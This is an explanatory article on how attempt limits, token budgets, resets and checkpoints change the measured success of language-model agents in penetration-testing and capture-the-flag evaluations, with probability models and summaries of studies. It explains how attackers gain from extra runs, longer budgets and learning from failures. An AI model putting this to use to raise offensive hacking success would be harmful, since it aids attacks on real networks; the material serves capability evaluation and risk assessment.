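# Attempt limits and rollback in evaluations of multi-step autonomous cyber operations

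## What counts as an attempt, a budget and a rollback

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model proposes a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the output before proposing the next one. This software, called a scaffold, runs that loop and gives the model tools and a memory. Companies, government institutes and university groups test such agents on penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The steps of a penetration test must be done in order. The tester has to learn which machines are on a network, gain a foothold on one of them, and work from there towards a goal such as a protected file. Evaluators often run these tests on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks and defences.

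Evaluations usually report results as a success rate, but "the agent succeeded in 30% of attempts" has no fixed meaning until the reader knows what counted as an attempt, how much the agent could use before the evaluator stopped it, and what happened after a failure. The rule for what happens after a failure can change the rate substantially on its own. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 50 runs in which an agent had become stuck on an engineering task, copied each stuck state, and let the same model continue from identical copies under two different rules. The agent recovered in 8% of cases when it could only continue from the stuck state, and in 30% when it could also return to an earlier saved state.

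### Step attempts, runs and campaigns

Attempts happen at three levels. A step attempt is one try at a single step. A run is one try at the whole task, from the starting state until the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. A campaign is all the step attempts or runs that an attacker makes towards one goal.

The success rate depends on the level at which attempts are counted. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a five-step task, completes the task in three of them, and succeeds in 31 of its 80 step attempts across all ten. Its success rate is 39% per step attempt and 30% per run. For the whole campaign it is 100%, because the attacker needs only one successful run.

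Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, precisely distinguish a run from its parts by describing an agent's work as two nested loops. The outer loop starts up to k runs, each with an empty memory. Within each run, the agent acts and reads the reply up to N times, and each of these exchanges, or turns, is added to its memory. Both loops end as soon as a check confirms that the agent has solved the task. Software can count runs and turns, but step attempts are harder to count because someone first has to decide where one ends and the next begins. For example, four commands against the same login page may be four step attempts or one.

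### What a budget counts

A budget, or cap, is the limit on what the agent may use. In the documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *Setting Limits* lists caps on clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and money. Inspect counts one call to the model as a turn, and a turn often produces several messages, so a cap of 30 messages allows fewer than 30 turns. Working time excludes time the agent spends waiting for a model connection or a person's approval. Clock time includes these waits, so under a clock-time cap alone, a slow connection leaves the agent less time to work.

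Two caps of the same size and in the same unit can allow very different numbers of turns. Inspect's token limit counts all tokens by default, including the conversation that the model rereads at every turn, but an evaluator can restrict it to the tokens that the model writes. If an agent's conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a turn, 500 of them its own, a cap of 500,000 on all tokens stops it in its 23rd turn, while the same cap on written tokens allows 1,000 turns. The number of turns that a dollar cap allows also changes with the price of the model.

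When a run reaches a cap, Inspect ends it early and scores it as it stands instead of treating the cap as an error. UK AISI notes that this score is nearly always "incorrect". An agent that was one step from the goal therefore counts as a failure, as does one that had made no progress. A success rate is easier to interpret when the evaluator also reports how many runs hit the cap.

A cap on what an agent can do within a run is different from a cap on the number of runs. UK AISI's reference page *inspect ai* lists "epochs", the number of times the software repeats each task, separately from the turn, token, time and cost limits. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) use question answering to explain why the difference matters in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* To name the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that person's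 nationality. An agent limited to one search per run cannot use the first result in a second search, so extra runs do not help. On questions that needed two separate lookups, success stopped rising once the agent had two rounds of searching.

The same argument applies to a chain of attack steps. If the shortest route to the goal takes 40 turns, an agent capped at 30 turns fails every run, however many runs it gets. But an agent sometimes commits early to a hopeless approach and repeats it, and then a fresh run helps more than a longer one. Ten runs of 30 turns therefore test different abilities from one run of 300 turns, even though the total number of turns is the same.

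### Forms of rollback

Rollback means returning the environment, the agent's context or both to an earlier state after a failure. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment, which comprises files, running processes and data held by outside services, from the agent's context, which is the record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads. Software can restore one without the other. For example, rewinding a conversation does not undo a change to a database.

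| Form | What happens to the environment | What happens to the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | It starts again from the original state | Usually erased; some designs pass on written lessons |
| Restored snapshot | It returns to a state saved during the run | Restored, kept, or restored with a note on the failure |
| Prepared start | It begins with some steps already complete | Restored from an earlier run, or empty apart from a briefing |
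| Change of plan | It keeps the effects of every action | Kept |

Repeated runs ordinarily start from a fresh copy of the environment, and in Wei and colleagues' scheme the agent's memory is empty at the start of every run. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a variant that reset the environment but let the agent keep its experiences from earlier tries. Later runs in this variant are not repetitions of the first, because the agent begins them with those experiences.

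When a rollback restores a snapshot, how it handles the agent's memory can matter as much as how it handles the environment. The full AgentRewind system restores both and adds a summary of the abandoned attempt. It completed 87.8% of 82 engineering tasks, against 62.2% for the same model without rollback. Leaving out the summary lowered the figure to 51.2%, and leaving the old context in place lowered it to 65.9%. Restoring the memory but not the environment gave the worst result, 43.9%. This was lower than with no rollback, probably because the agent's memory no longer matched its files.

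Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, found smaller gaps in simulated science experiments: 76.75% with both restoration and retained lessons, 70.48% with lessons alone and 69.37% with restoration alone. Their system filters the agent's memory, keeping a route it discovered, for example, but dropping the belief that it still holds what it collected along the way. Neither study tested attacks on networks, so these effect sizes may not transfer, but an attacking agent faces the same problem if it remembers gaining access to a machine that the evaluator has since restored.

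How far back the agent goes after a failure is a separate choice. Under a full reset, any failure returns it to the start of the task. Under full retention, it loses only that attempt at the step and keeps every step it has passed. A checkpoint is an intermediate option that returns the agent to a saved point after a later failure.

A prepared start uses a saved state as the beginning of a new try. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that collects training examples of computer tasks. One of its two methods for hard tasks that stay unsolved in ordinary runs is to split the task into milestones. Whenever the agent passes a milestone, the system saves the workspace and the agent's context, and later tries at the next milestone restore both. An evaluator can also build such a state by hand. The agent then has no memory of the earlier steps and needs a briefing on what it would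 have learned from them. What the briefing includes affects how hard the rest of the task is. "Testing each step from a prepared state" covers the use of such states for estimation.

"Backtracking" can mean either changing the plan or returning to an earlier state, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether an agent's mistakes stayed in place. The penetration-testing agent in *ZERO-APT* (2026) "backtracks" when a defender detects one of its actions, and its planning component then chooses another path in the next round. It can also redirect its plan within a round, with a cap of three attempts. Neither change by itself returns the network to an earlier state. By contrast, the web-browsing agent in *WebOperator* (2025) backtracks by restoring an earlier page and replaying its actions from there.

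A rollback may also undo only some of an agent's changes. AgentRewind restores the files in its workspace but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Planarian can also undo supported changes to remote services, because it records an action that reverses each one. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), distinguishes rollback of an agent's internal state, of a half-finished workflow and of effects already released into the world, and finds the last the rarest. Some actions also make saved states unusable, and *WebOperator* describes destructive actions after which returning to the starting page is impossible or unsafe. In a cyber evaluation, restoring a snapshot of only the attacker's machine leaves the target's logs, alerts and locked accounts as they were.

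### Stateful and non-stateful environments

The target determines whether an attacker can repeat a run. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if it retains the effects of past actions and nobody can return it exactly to its original condition. A login page that locks an account after several failures is stateful because failed guesses can prevent later ones. They call an environment non-stateful if it is reversible or exists in identical copies. Their example is the analysis of a program file on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can copy the file and take it apart any number of times.

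They class penetration tests as stateful tasks and limit the attacker to one run, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, for instance on a replica of the target. Their measurements are in "Experiments that vary the number and length of runs". The limit of one run is a simplification, because an attacker who has locked one account can often try another way in, but cannot start again from the same state. These further tries are part of the campaign, and their chances of success depend on what the earlier ones left behind.

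The same network can also be non-stateful for an evaluator and stateful for an attacker. An evaluator who can rebuild a cyber range's machines at will can start each of ten runs on a fresh copy of the network. An attacker would make all ten tries on the one real network that the range imitates, and its defenders may have noticed the first.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Two quantities summarise repeated runs. The probability that a single run succeeds is pass@1, and the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k. The usual way to estimate them comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator makes n runs, where n is at least k, counts the c successes and computes:

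pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The denominator is the number of possible sets of k runs from the n, and the numerator is the number of those sets that contain only failures.

If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − 7/10, or 30%, for k = 1. It is 1 − 35/120, or 71%, for k = 3, and 1 − 21/252, or 92%, for k = 5. From k = 8 onwards the estimate is 100%, because only seven runs failed. Ten runs are too few to support that figure, since an agent with a true success rate of 30% would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. A simpler method, putting the observed 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 66% for three runs and 83% for five. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and that its results are too low on average.

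For the same ten runs, the estimate is much lower if all three drawn runs must succeed. Only one of the 120 possible sets of three runs consists of the three successes, so the estimated chance is 0.8%. The 71% figure applies to an attacker who can retry freely and needs one success, and the 0.8% figure applies to someone who needs the agent to work every time. If the target allows only one run, the relevant figure is 30%.

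The formula assumes that runs are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises code evaluations that set n to the number of test cases in one submission. Counting the step attempts within one run as separate runs would be the same mistake. Runs are also not independent if the model carries lessons from one to the next. When Wei and colleagues let the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, they stopped using the formula and recorded only whether any of the k runs succeeded.

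Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful run among the k. This is often doubtful for code, since a user may have no tests to tell a correct program from a wrong one. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers in cyber operations usually see at once whether they gained access. In this respect pass@k suits attacks better than programming, but it doesn't penalise failed runs, each of which might alert a defender.

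A benchmark's published score is an average over tasks, so it also doesn't show how an agent's successes are spread across them. An agent that always solves three tasks out of ten and never the other seven has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does an agent that solves each of the ten tasks in 30% of runs. The first agent's pass@5 is still 30%, while the second's is about 83%.

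## How caps and resets change the chance of completing a chain of steps

The pass@k formula treats a run as a single event that succeeds or fails, but a multi-step operation is a chain of events. The chance of completing the chain depends on how the rules allocate attempts and how much progress each failure erases. Elementary probability can show how large the effect can be.

Suppose a task has k steps that the agent must pass in order. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, and the agent may make at most B attempts in total. The example throughout this section uses k = 4, p = 1/2 and B = 12. Twelve attempts have 2^12, or 4,096, equally likely sequences of successes and failures, so the chance of finishing under a given rule is the number of sequences in which the agent finishes, divided by 4,096. If the agent finishes early, treating its unused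 attempts as if it had made them doesn't change the result.

### Six rules for the same twelve attempts

A single run that ends at the first failure succeeds only if the agent passes all four steps in a row, which has probability p^k, here 1/16, or 6%. The probability that n fresh runs all fail is (1 − p^k)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^k)^n. With three runs, which use at most twelve step attempts in total, this is 1 − (15/16)^3 = 721/4,096, or 18%.

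Under a cap on runs, if a run fails at its first step, the agent has used one of the four attempts set aside for that run and loses the other three. If the evaluator caps step attempts instead, the agent can use those three in further runs. This is full reset with a pooled budget, since each failure still sends the agent back to the start. The agent finishes if the twelve attempts contain four successes in a row.

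MathPages' *Bernoulli Trials* gives a recurrence for the chance of such a streak. Let R(j) be the chance that a streak of k successes occurs within the first j attempts. The first streak ends exactly at attempt j if the last k attempts succeed, the attempt before them fails, and no streak occurs earlier. For j above k this gives:

R(j) = R(j−1) + p^k × (1 − p) × [1 − R(j−k−1)]

In the example, R(4) is 1/16, or 6.25%. Each of the next four attempts adds 1/32, which brings R(8) to 18.75%. After that, an earlier streak may already have completed the chain, so each attempt adds slightly less, and R(12) is 29.9%. That is 1,224 of the 4,096 possible sequences, and 1,224 is the twelfth term of *A050232* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

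An evaluator can also divide the budget by step, allowing m tries at each and letting the agent keep the steps it has passed. The agent then passes a given step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m and the whole chain with probability (1 − (1 − p)^m)^k. With p = 1/2 and k = 4, three tries per step give (7/8)^4 = 2,401/4,096, or 59%. This method also wastes some tries, because an agent that passes a step on its first try cannot save the other two for a later step that needs more than three.

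Full retention with a pooled budget removes that waste. The agent finishes if at least k of the B attempts succeed, in any positions:

C(B, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(B−k) + … + C(B, B) × p^B

Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 have zero, one, two or three successes and so fail to complete the chain. The remaining 3,797 complete it, so the chance of completion is 93%.

A halfway checkpoint falls between full reset and full retention. The agent needs two successes in a row to reach the checkpoint, then two more in a row to finish. The number of ways to reach the checkpoint at exactly attempt 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, respectively, and the second half has the same pattern. For example, to finish at exactly attempt 6, the agent can take 2 attempts for the first half and 4 for the second (1 × 2 ways), 3 and 3 (1 × 1), or 4 and 2 (2 × 1), which makes 5 ways. The counts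 for finishing at attempts 4 to 12 are 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 38, 71, 130 and 235. Each sequence that finishes at attempt n can be extended to 2^(12−n) twelve-attempt sequences, so the agent finishes in 2,555 of the 4,096 possible sequences, or 62%.

| Rule | The agent finishes if | Sequences out of 4,096 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The first four attempts all succeed | 256 | 6% |
| Three fresh runs | All four attempts succeed in at least one of three blocks of four | 721 | 18% |
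| Full reset, pooled attempts | Four successes in a row occur anywhere | 1,224 | 30% |
| Three tries per step | Each of four groups of three contains a success | 2,401 | 59% |
| One checkpoint halfway | Two successes in a row occur, and later two more | 2,555 | 62% |
| Full retention, pooled attempts | At least four attempts succeed | 3,797 | 93% |

The agent is equally capable in every row. The first row uses only four attempts, but the other five each allow twelve, and their results still range from 18% to 93%.

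Whether a cap counts complete runs or step attempts matters as much as its size. Twelve complete runs give a chance of 1 − (15/16)^12, or 54%, against 30% for twelve step attempts under full reset, because twelve runs can contain up to 48 step attempts. Moving a checkpoint from halfway to just after the first or third step lowers the chance from 62% to 50%, because the agent then has to pass three steps in a row.

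The single-run rate does not determine the other rates. Suppose three of the four steps always succeed and the fourth has a 1-in-16 chance on each attempt. A single run still succeeds 6% of the time. But under full retention, the chance of completing the chain within twelve attempts is 44%, compared with 93% when all four steps are equally hard, because the agent has only nine tries at the hard step.

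Under full reset, the order of the steps also matters. If the hard step comes first, each failure uses one attempt and the chance of completing the chain is again 44%. If it comes last, each failure uses four attempts and the chance is 18%. When a benchmark starts with easy setup steps and resets after every failure, the agent therefore uses many of its attempts to repeat the setup.

### Segments between checkpoints

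*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), covers full reset, full retention and everything between them in one model. The model divides the chain into consecutive segments. An agent that fails returns to the start of its current segment but keeps the segments it has completed. For a chain of k steps, full reset is one segment of k steps, and full retention is k segments of one step. The halfway checkpoint in the example makes two segments of two steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues developed the model to work out what a test record with no successes implies about a longer campaign, which is discussed in "Testing each step from a prepared state".

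The chance of finishing follows from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the budget. Let W(i, R) be the chance of finishing when the agent has passed i steps and has R attempts left. With no attempts left, W is 1 if the agent has finished and 0 otherwise. With R attempts left:

W(i, R) = p × W(i+1, R−1) + (1 − p) × W(start of the current segment, R−1)

Success moves the agent one step forward, failure returns it to the start of the segment, and either outcome uses one attempt. A short program can compute the values for any division of the chain into segments, even if p differs from step to step.

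The model also gives the average number of attempts needed when there is no cap. A pass through a segment runs from its start until the first failure or the segment's end, and takes 1 + p + p^2 + … attempts on average, with one term for each step. In the example, a pass through a two-step segment takes 1.5 attempts on average and succeeds a quarter of the time, so completing the segment takes an average of 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6 attempts. The whole task then takes an average of 12 attempts with a halfway checkpoint, 30 under full reset and 8 under full retention.

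### How the chance grows when success is rare

Most of the differences in the example are within a factor of five. They become far larger when each step is hard, because the number of ways the required successes can be arranged among the attempts grows at different rates under different rules.

Under full reset, the k successes must be consecutive. A streak can start at about B places, each with probability p^k, so the chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k. MathWorld's *Run* gives the exact average number of separate streaks of at least k successes as p^k × [1 + (B − k)(1 − p)], which is close to B × p^k when p is small and B is large.

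Under full retention, the k successes can fall on any k of the B attempts. There are C(B, k) such choices, or about B^k/k! when B is large, and each has probability p^k, so the chance of completing the chain is roughly (B × p)^k/k!. The formula divides by k! because the order of the steps is fixed, so any k successful attempts can complete the k steps in only one way.

With checkpoints, the agent needs a separate streak of successes for each segment, and it can complete each streak early or late. With s segments, the chance of completing the chain is roughly B^s × p^k/s!. Because B is raised to the power s, the number of segments determines how much an attacker gains from more attempts. For a four-step task, doubling B doubles the chance under full reset, quadruples it with one checkpoint, and multiplies it by 16 under full retention. With p at 0.1% and 100 attempts, the chances are about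 1 in 10 billion, 1 in 200 million and 1 in 240,000, respectively.

These approximations hold only while success is rare. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive the full-reset formula for small B × p^k and the full-retention formula for small B × p. The example with even odds is far outside those ranges, and the formulas would give it a 75% chance under full reset and a meaningless 5,400% under full retention.

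A segment of length ℓ needs roughly 1/p^ℓ attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a segment active when the budget is far below that number, so the agent rarely completes it, and free when the budget is far above it, so the agent almost always does. Only active segments remain in the formula. As the budget grows, the longest segments are the last to become free, so with a large budget the longest stretch without a checkpoint largely determines the result.

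With four steps, a success probability p of 1% per step and a budget of 10,000 attempts, an agent has about a 0.01% chance of finishing under full reset. A checkpoint after the third step raises the chance to about 1%. The limit is almost entirely the three-step segment before the checkpoint, which takes about a million attempts on average, while the final step takes about a hundred. If the checkpoint comes after the second step instead, each two-step segment takes about 10,000 attempts on average, and the chance rises to about 26%. Under full retention, the agent almost always finishes. Readers who are told only that the agent "resumed from checkpoints" therefore can't tell whether its chance was 1% or 26%.

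The middle position in this example falls between the two categories because completing a two-step segment within the budget is neither rare nor nearly certain. Such a segment uses a random share of the attempts, leaving fewer for the others. For a three-step and a one-step segment with B × p equal to 2, the analysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues gives a chance of completing the chain that is about 57% of what it would be if the one-step segment used no attempts.

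### A bound from counting completion windows

The approximations become accurate only in the limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove an upper limit that holds for every budget of at least k attempts. Choose any a of the segments. The chance of finishing within B attempts is at most:

C(B − k + a, a) × the product of the success probabilities of all steps in the chosen segments

The proof counts the positions at which the chosen segments could be completed. In the four-step example with a halfway checkpoint, the agent completes the first half at attempt b1 and the second half at attempt b2. The earliest possible values are 2 and 4, so the delays are x1 = b1 − 2 and x2 = b2 − 4. The second half needs at least two more attempts, so x2 cannot be smaller than x1. With twelve attempts, neither delay can exceed 8. These conditions allow C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of whole numbers.

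For each pair, the last two attempts before the checkpoint and the last two before the finish must succeed. These two windows never overlap. The probability that all four attempts succeed is at most p^4, and every way of finishing belongs to one of the 45 pairs, so the chance of finishing is at most 45 × p^4. This bound is too high because it ignores the attempts outside the windows, many of which must fail for the completion times to be as stated.

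With four steps, twelve attempts and p at 5%, the excess is small under full reset and larger under full retention:

| Rule | Possible completion windows | Bound | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 9 | 0.0056% | 0.0054% |
| One checkpoint halfway | 45 | 0.028% | 0.026% |
| Full retention | 495 | 0.31% | 0.22% |

The bound is of little use at even odds. It gives 56% for full reset, compared with the exact figure of 30%, and more than 100% for the other two rules.

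Choosing which segments to include can tighten the bound when some are easy. In the example with 10,000 attempts and a checkpoint after the third step, including both segments gives a bound of 50%. Leaving out the one-step segment treats it as certain to succeed and lowers the bound to 1.0%, close to the true figure. The bound is higher with the easy segment because including it adds thousands of possible completion times but only one more factor of 1%.

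The bound does not require independent attempts. The agent may adapt, remember, take advice from a user or stop early, as long as three conditions are met. First, the agent can move along the chain only as the reset rule allows, with no shortcuts. Second, every attempt uses one unit of the budget. Third, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next step is no higher than the probability the formula uses for that step. Using an average success rate for each step does not satisfy the third condition, because the agent's chance may be much higher than average after some histories.

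### Causes shared between attempts

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-step task to show how average success rates can give a wrong estimate of the chance of completing a chain. Suppose a hidden factor, fixed before the campaign begins, decides the result of every attempt. With probability r all attempts succeed, and otherwise all fail. The target might run software that the agent either knows well or cannot handle at all. An evaluator who tests either step in fresh campaigns finds a success rate of r. If the steps were independent, the probability of passing both within two attempts would be r^2. The true probability is r, because an agent that passes the first step is certain to pass the second. If r is 10%, the campaign succeeds 10% of the time, compared with the 1% an evaluator would calculate by assuming independence.

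A shared cause also makes extra tries useless, because every attempt fails if the factor is unfavourable. In the four-step example, a hidden factor with even odds makes the chance of completing the chain 50% under all six rules. The independent model gives 6% for one run and 93% for full retention, so it understates the agent's chance in the first case and overstates it in the second. The direction of the error depends on how much the rule relies on retries.

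A hidden factor shared between steps raises the chance of passing them together. The effect is different when each step has its own hidden factor, such as whether the agent has the skill that step needs. The steps are then independent, but repeated attempts at one step always end the same way. Retries never help, and the agent needs a favourable factor at all four steps, so all six rules give a 6% chance of completing the chain. More generally, retries help less when attempts at the same step share a cause.

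Real agents probably fall between these extremes. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares published results from software-engineering agents with the success rates expected if runs were independent. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one run and 49.5% within five fresh runs, compared with an expected 86.7% for five independent runs. OpenHands solved 26.8% in one run and 44.1% within five, compared with an expected 79.0%. Yang attributes both gaps to correlated task difficulty.

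Such gaps can appear even if the runs at each task are independent, because the single-run rates average over easy and hard tasks, as in the ten-task example earlier. The comparison therefore shows that putting a benchmark's average into 1 − (1 − p)^n can give a badly wrong estimate, but not how much runs at the same task depend on each other. None of these results comes from cyber operations, but a set of cyber tasks that mixes easy and hard targets would produce the same error.

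### Learning from failed attempts

*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) analyses a task with N steps, each with b options, one of them correct. If a failure uses up only that attempt, an agent that guesses at random and may repeat its mistakes needs on average N × b calls, while one that remembers and rules out failed options needs N × (b + 1)/2.

Even odds correspond to two options per step, so the formulas apply directly to the four-step example. Under full retention, the average falls from 8 attempts to 6 and the maximum is 8, so twelve attempts are always enough. The change is larger under full reset, where the agent's chance of finishing within twelve attempts rises from 30% to 88%. Each step can now fail only once, and a failure at step i uses up i attempts, so the agent exceeds the cap only if its first guess is wrong at steps 2, 3 and 4, which happens in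 two of the sixteen possible cases. With three runs, the chance rises from 18% to 69%, but only if the evaluator lets the agent keep its memory between runs.

This kind of elimination works only if the target stays the same. In tests that used simple programs instead of a language model, Anand and colleagues found that when hidden values changed at random during the task, success could not rise above a certain limit, however good the tracking was.

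Remembering a failure can also make the next attempt worse, because the agent may return to its old mistake. Yang models this with one success probability for the first run, p0, and a lower one, p1, for every later run made with the failed attempts still in the agent's context. The chance of at least one success in K runs is then:

p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)]

Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three consecutive tries. If the tries were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives the observed 81.2% if p1 is 11.3%, but this is weak evidence because Yang chose p1 to match that one figure. Unequal task difficulty could explain the shortfall just as well, and Yang's comparison of fresh runs found even larger gaps, although those runs kept no context from earlier tries.

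Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry, but a summary of the failed attempt helped in the experiments by Zhuang and colleagues described earlier. Keeping a record of a failed attempt therefore raises the chance of success when the agent draws accurate lessons from it, and lowers it when the record misleads the agent.

### Other routes, skipped steps and lasting damage

The chain model allows only one route to the goal. A real network often has several, and a competent attacker who fails on one can try another. If a second, unrelated four-step route exists and the agent gets one run at each, its chance of reaching the goal is 12% instead of 6%. Extra routes can also lower the chance within a fixed budget if the agent uses attempts on one that doesn't lead to the goal.

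Skipping a step has a clearer effect, because an agent that finds a way around one of the four steps needs only three successes. Its chance of completing the chain rises from 6% to 12.5% in a single run, from 30% to 58% under full reset and from 93% to 98% under full retention. Both other routes and skipped steps break the condition that the agent moves only along the chain, so the completion-window bound is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

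Lasting damage to the environment, such as a locked account, by contrast lowers the chance of completing the chain when retries are allowed. Suppose one failure in ten ends the campaign. A single run is unaffected, because it ends at its first failure anyway. Under full reset, the chance of completion falls from 30% to 24%, and under full retention it falls from 93% to 66%. If every failure ended the campaign, the chance would be 6% under all six rules. The completion-window bound stays valid in these cases, because it requires only an upper limit on the chance of success at each step.

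The table applies these changes to the four-step example. Each column changes only one assumption.

| Rule | Independent attempts | One hidden factor for the campaign | One hidden factor per step | Failed options never repeated | One failure in ten ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 6% | 50% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Three runs | 18% | 50% | 6% | 69% | 16% |
| Full reset | 30% | 50% | 6% | 88% | 24% |
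| Three tries per step | 59% | 50% | 6% | 100% | 47% |
| One checkpoint halfway | 62% | 50% | 6% | 100% | 46% |
| Full retention | 93% | 50% | 6% | 100% | 66% |

Tests of real agents usually involve several of these effects at once. An agent might learn which options fail while its failures gradually close off the target, and the two effects could nearly cancel in the overall success rate. To separate them, an evaluator has to record the result of each step attempt in order and check whether the agent's chance of completing a given step rises or falls after earlier failures.

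## Experiments that vary the number and length of runs

The formulas above need the agent's chance of passing each step, which evaluators rarely know. An evaluator can instead give one agent different budgets and measure how often it completes the task under each. Most such experiments use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string (the flag) by exploiting a weakness in a program, a website or a cipher. Software can check the flag, and each run can start from a fresh copy of the task.

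### More runs and more turns

In 2025, Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available programming model, on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 tasks from four other competitions. They ran the agent 12 times on each task and estimated pass@k for k from 1 to 10. They also raised the turn limit from 10 to 30 and removed the tool that let the agent give up, so that it would keep working on hard tasks.

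More runs and more turns both raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. Later runs add less because the first few already solve the tasks on which the agent often succeeds. The agent often wasted extra turns by repeating the same command. Long runs could also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, especially if the scaffold did not trim old messages.

Wei and colleagues then compared several ways of using eight hours of computing on one H100 GPU, which cost under $36. On 36 test tasks from InterCode CTF, a single run of up to 20 turns succeeded 58% of the time. Within the eight GPU-hours, the success rate rose to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

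The same budget covered up to 33 runs of 20 turns (at most 660 turns per task) but only 5 runs of 50 turns (at most 250). Long runs probably cost more per turn because the model reprocesses a growing conversation. Repeated short runs also become cheaper, since later runs can skip tasks the agent has already solved.

The best use of the budget was to revise the prompt after each failure. The model read the record of the failed run and its own earlier revisions, then wrote a short note that included one thing to stop doing. The next run started with this note added to the task description. The extra work reduced the number of runs that fit in the budget to 15, but these still achieved more than the 33 independent runs. The note helps the agent avoid the mistake that made the last run fail, which an independent run can repeat. This matches the four-step example, in which never repeating a failed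 option raised the chance of success within three runs from 18% to 69%.

An attacker who gets only one run cannot use either method. For that case, Wei and colleagues raised the cap from 20 to 80 turns and found no further gain beyond 40. Reaching 40 turns took 2.53 GPU-hours, so more than two-thirds of the budget was left when extra turns stopped helping.

The confidence intervals cover variation between runs on the same tasks, but not the choice of tasks. With 36 tasks, a change on a single one can move the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The gain may differ on another set of tasks, or with a model less prone to loops.

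### Budgets of millions of tokens

More recent agents can use much longer runs. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's scaffold used compaction, which lets a model track a long history within a fixed context window, and Irregular took a similar approach.

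Both groups found that larger budgets raised success, and that the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Raising the budget from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as raising it from 2.5 million to 5 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens.

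The cost of a single run was modest. With a 50-million-token cap, AISI spent about $10 per run on average and less than $60 on the most expensive run. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. The expense comes mainly from repeating runs over many tasks.

These results do not show how much of the improvement since the experiment by Wei and colleagues comes from better models, because the scaffolds and tasks also changed. AISI used the same type of scaffold for its older and newer models, so the difference in their performance is easier to attribute to the models. It also warns that its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and that the curves and plateaus could shift with more runs.

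AISI's later report *More compute, more capability* (2026) extends the tests to other kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack.

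The same report compares 78 cyber tasks by the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve them. Tasks that take a skilled person longer generally needed more tokens. As a rough guide across cyber and software tasks, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On one simulated network, discussed in "Repeated runs on simulated networks", no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

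### Reading a success curve from long runs

An evaluator can use one set of runs to find the success rate at many token caps. Each run gets a large cap, and the evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. The success rate at any smaller cap is the share of runs that succeeded within it.

Suppose an agent makes five runs of up to 50 million tokens. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success rate is 20% at a cap of 2.5 million, 40% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. The same five runs give the success rate at every cap up to 50 million, so differences between caps cannot come from one cap having had luckier runs than another.

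*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this method and applies it to caps on money, tokens and tool calls. On Cybench, success rose with spending and token use, though its sensitivity to the budget was "far from uniform". On a set of defensive tasks, more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher.

Cutting runs short assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller cap. This is reasonable if the agent is not told its budget. An agent told that it has only 20 turns may skip careful exploration and immediately try the most promising route, so its true success rate at that cap could be higher or lower than the curve's estimate. Zhai and colleagues avoided the assumption by making separate runs for every cap, which requires more runs and adds random variation between points.

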